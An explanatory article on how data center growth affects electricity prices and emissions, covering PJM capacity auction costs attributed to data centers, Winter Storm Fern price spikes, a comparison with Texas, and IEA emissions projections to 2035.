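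None of this shows that data centers lower prices, because cheap power may attract companies that use a lot of electricity and so cause load growth. High prices can also reduce demand, which the IEA suggests happened in Europe. The IEA's comparison doesn't adjust for fuel costs, taxes or subsidies. A regression can adjust for some of these differences between states, but it can't easily separate cause from effect when prices and demand influence each other.

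Average prices can also fall without anyone's bill falling. Suppose a state's customers buy 10 TWh at an average of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a data center then buys 1 TWh at 8 cents. The state's average drops to 14.4 cents, even though existing customers pay the same as before. Statewide averages can also hide a large price increase in the one area where data centers cluster.

The biggest weakness is probably the period covered, 2019 to 2024. Load growth in those years included factories and homes as well as data centers, and much of it took place on grids with spare capacity. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers then rose by half in 2025 alone. Past comparisons are a poor guide to what happens when very large sites connect quickly to a grid already short of capacity, as in PJM.

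### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and delivered about 820 TWh in the year to July 2026, close to 3% of world consumption. It pays for electricity and, separately, for capacity, which is a promise that a power plant will be available during a future year. PJM uses its forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy, then holds an auction, and customers eventually pay the cost.

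Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), from the independent company that oversees PJM's markets, gives these wholesale costs for January to July:

| Cost per MWh | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | $23.96 |
| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | $11.23 |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | $1.14 |
| Other | $1.71 | $2.34 | $0.63 |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | $36.96 |

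The monitor calculated that the total price in 2026 would have been $106.05 without data centers' effect on capacity costs. The $10.48 difference is 9% of the total price and more than half of the capacity cost. If utilities passed it on evenly, a household drawing 1 kilowatt on average would pay about $92 more a year. Actual bills will vary because states and utilities divide the costs differently.

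Data centers' effect through the capacity market explains at most 28% of the increase since 2025. Most of the increase was in energy costs, and much of that came from Winter Storm Fern in late January. The total cost for that month reached $191 per MWh. When a power line is over its limit and no available plant can relieve it, a penalty price applies, normally $2,000 per MWh. This penalty accounted for 45% of the increase in energy prices in the first half of the year, and fuel and related costs accounted for 35%. The monitor blames PJM for part of this, saying operators usually triggered the penalty by lowering the lines' limits without good reason.

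The E&E News headline about the first quarter, *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*, is therefore misleading. Capacity costs rose 398%, but from such a low base that they accounted for only about a quarter of the total increase, judging by the monitor's monthly figures.

The 9% could still be too low. It excludes any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). On 26 May, for example, power lines in Virginia's Data Center Alley exceeded their limits for several hours.

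Electricity use in PJM rose by only 1.8% between the two periods, while the total wholesale bill rose by 49%, from $38.0 billion to $56.7 billion. The capacity part of the bill could rise so much because capacity auctions are based on the demand that PJM expects, including demand from buildings that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for data centers that hadn't been built. Speculative requests in connection queues can therefore raise bills, and if developers cancel or delay those projects, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

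The next auction, in July 2026, also cost $16.4 billion. It secured 138 GW for the year starting in June 2028, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026). Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the auction's cost to data centers, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the combined cost of the last four auctions.

These amounts assume that data center load disappears and everything else about the market stays the same. Slow growth in supply was just as necessary for the price increase, and the same data centers would have raised prices less if new plants could have connected quickly. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that obstacles outside the market are keeping developers from adding power plants fast enough, while PJM expects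 its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030. The IEA also mentions long waits to connect new plants and a rule change that reduced the capacity credited to some gas plants.

The monitor wants large data centers to bring their own generation or wait to connect until there is enough capacity to serve them. Some developers plan to build gas plants on site, but most of that capacity is years away.

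Texas, where requests from data centers are even larger, had no comparable increase in expected prices. In March 2026, contracts for future power in north Texas had roughly level prices through 2030, apart from seasonal swings. Texas has no capacity auction, so demand forecasts don't turn directly into payments. The IEA suggests that traders expect new solar, wind and batteries to keep up with demand, and doubt that all the requested data centers will open. Few contracts for distant years are traded, so these prices are only a rough guide, and traders could be wrong about both the new supply and the data centers.

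### Emissions from data centers

The IEA projects that data centers' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 2% of the power sector's total. That percentage looks slightly low, because if 350 million tonnes were exactly 2%, the world's power plants would be emitting 17.5 billion tonnes, compared with around 14 billion now.

In its central case, the IEA expects data centers to use about 1,190 TWh in 2035, almost two and a half times as much as in 2025. Their emissions would only double, so each kilowatt-hour would cause about a fifth less carbon dioxide than today, roughly 290 grams instead of 360. The IEA's other cases for 2035 range from 942 to 1,637 TWh. With the central case's mix of power plants, emissions would be between about 275 and 480 million tonnes.

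Gas is the main reason the improvement isn't larger. The IEA expects that by 2030 renewables will generate 360 TWh for data centers and gas plants about 340 TWh, more than double their current contribution. Coal, mostly in China, would still supply about 20% of the total, and nuclear would supply nearly 120 TWh.

Data center companies have signed agreements to buy renewable electricity equal to almost half of the sector's current use, but the electricity data centers draw from the grid is dirtier than those contracts suggest. The wind or solar farm may be far from the data center and may not generate when the data center needs power, while the local grid runs partly on gas or coal. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use with low-emission power in every hour by 2030. The IEA calculates that solar, wind and batteries can match up to 80% of hourly use at about the same cost as annual contracts,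 but getting close to 100% usually costs more because it takes more storage.
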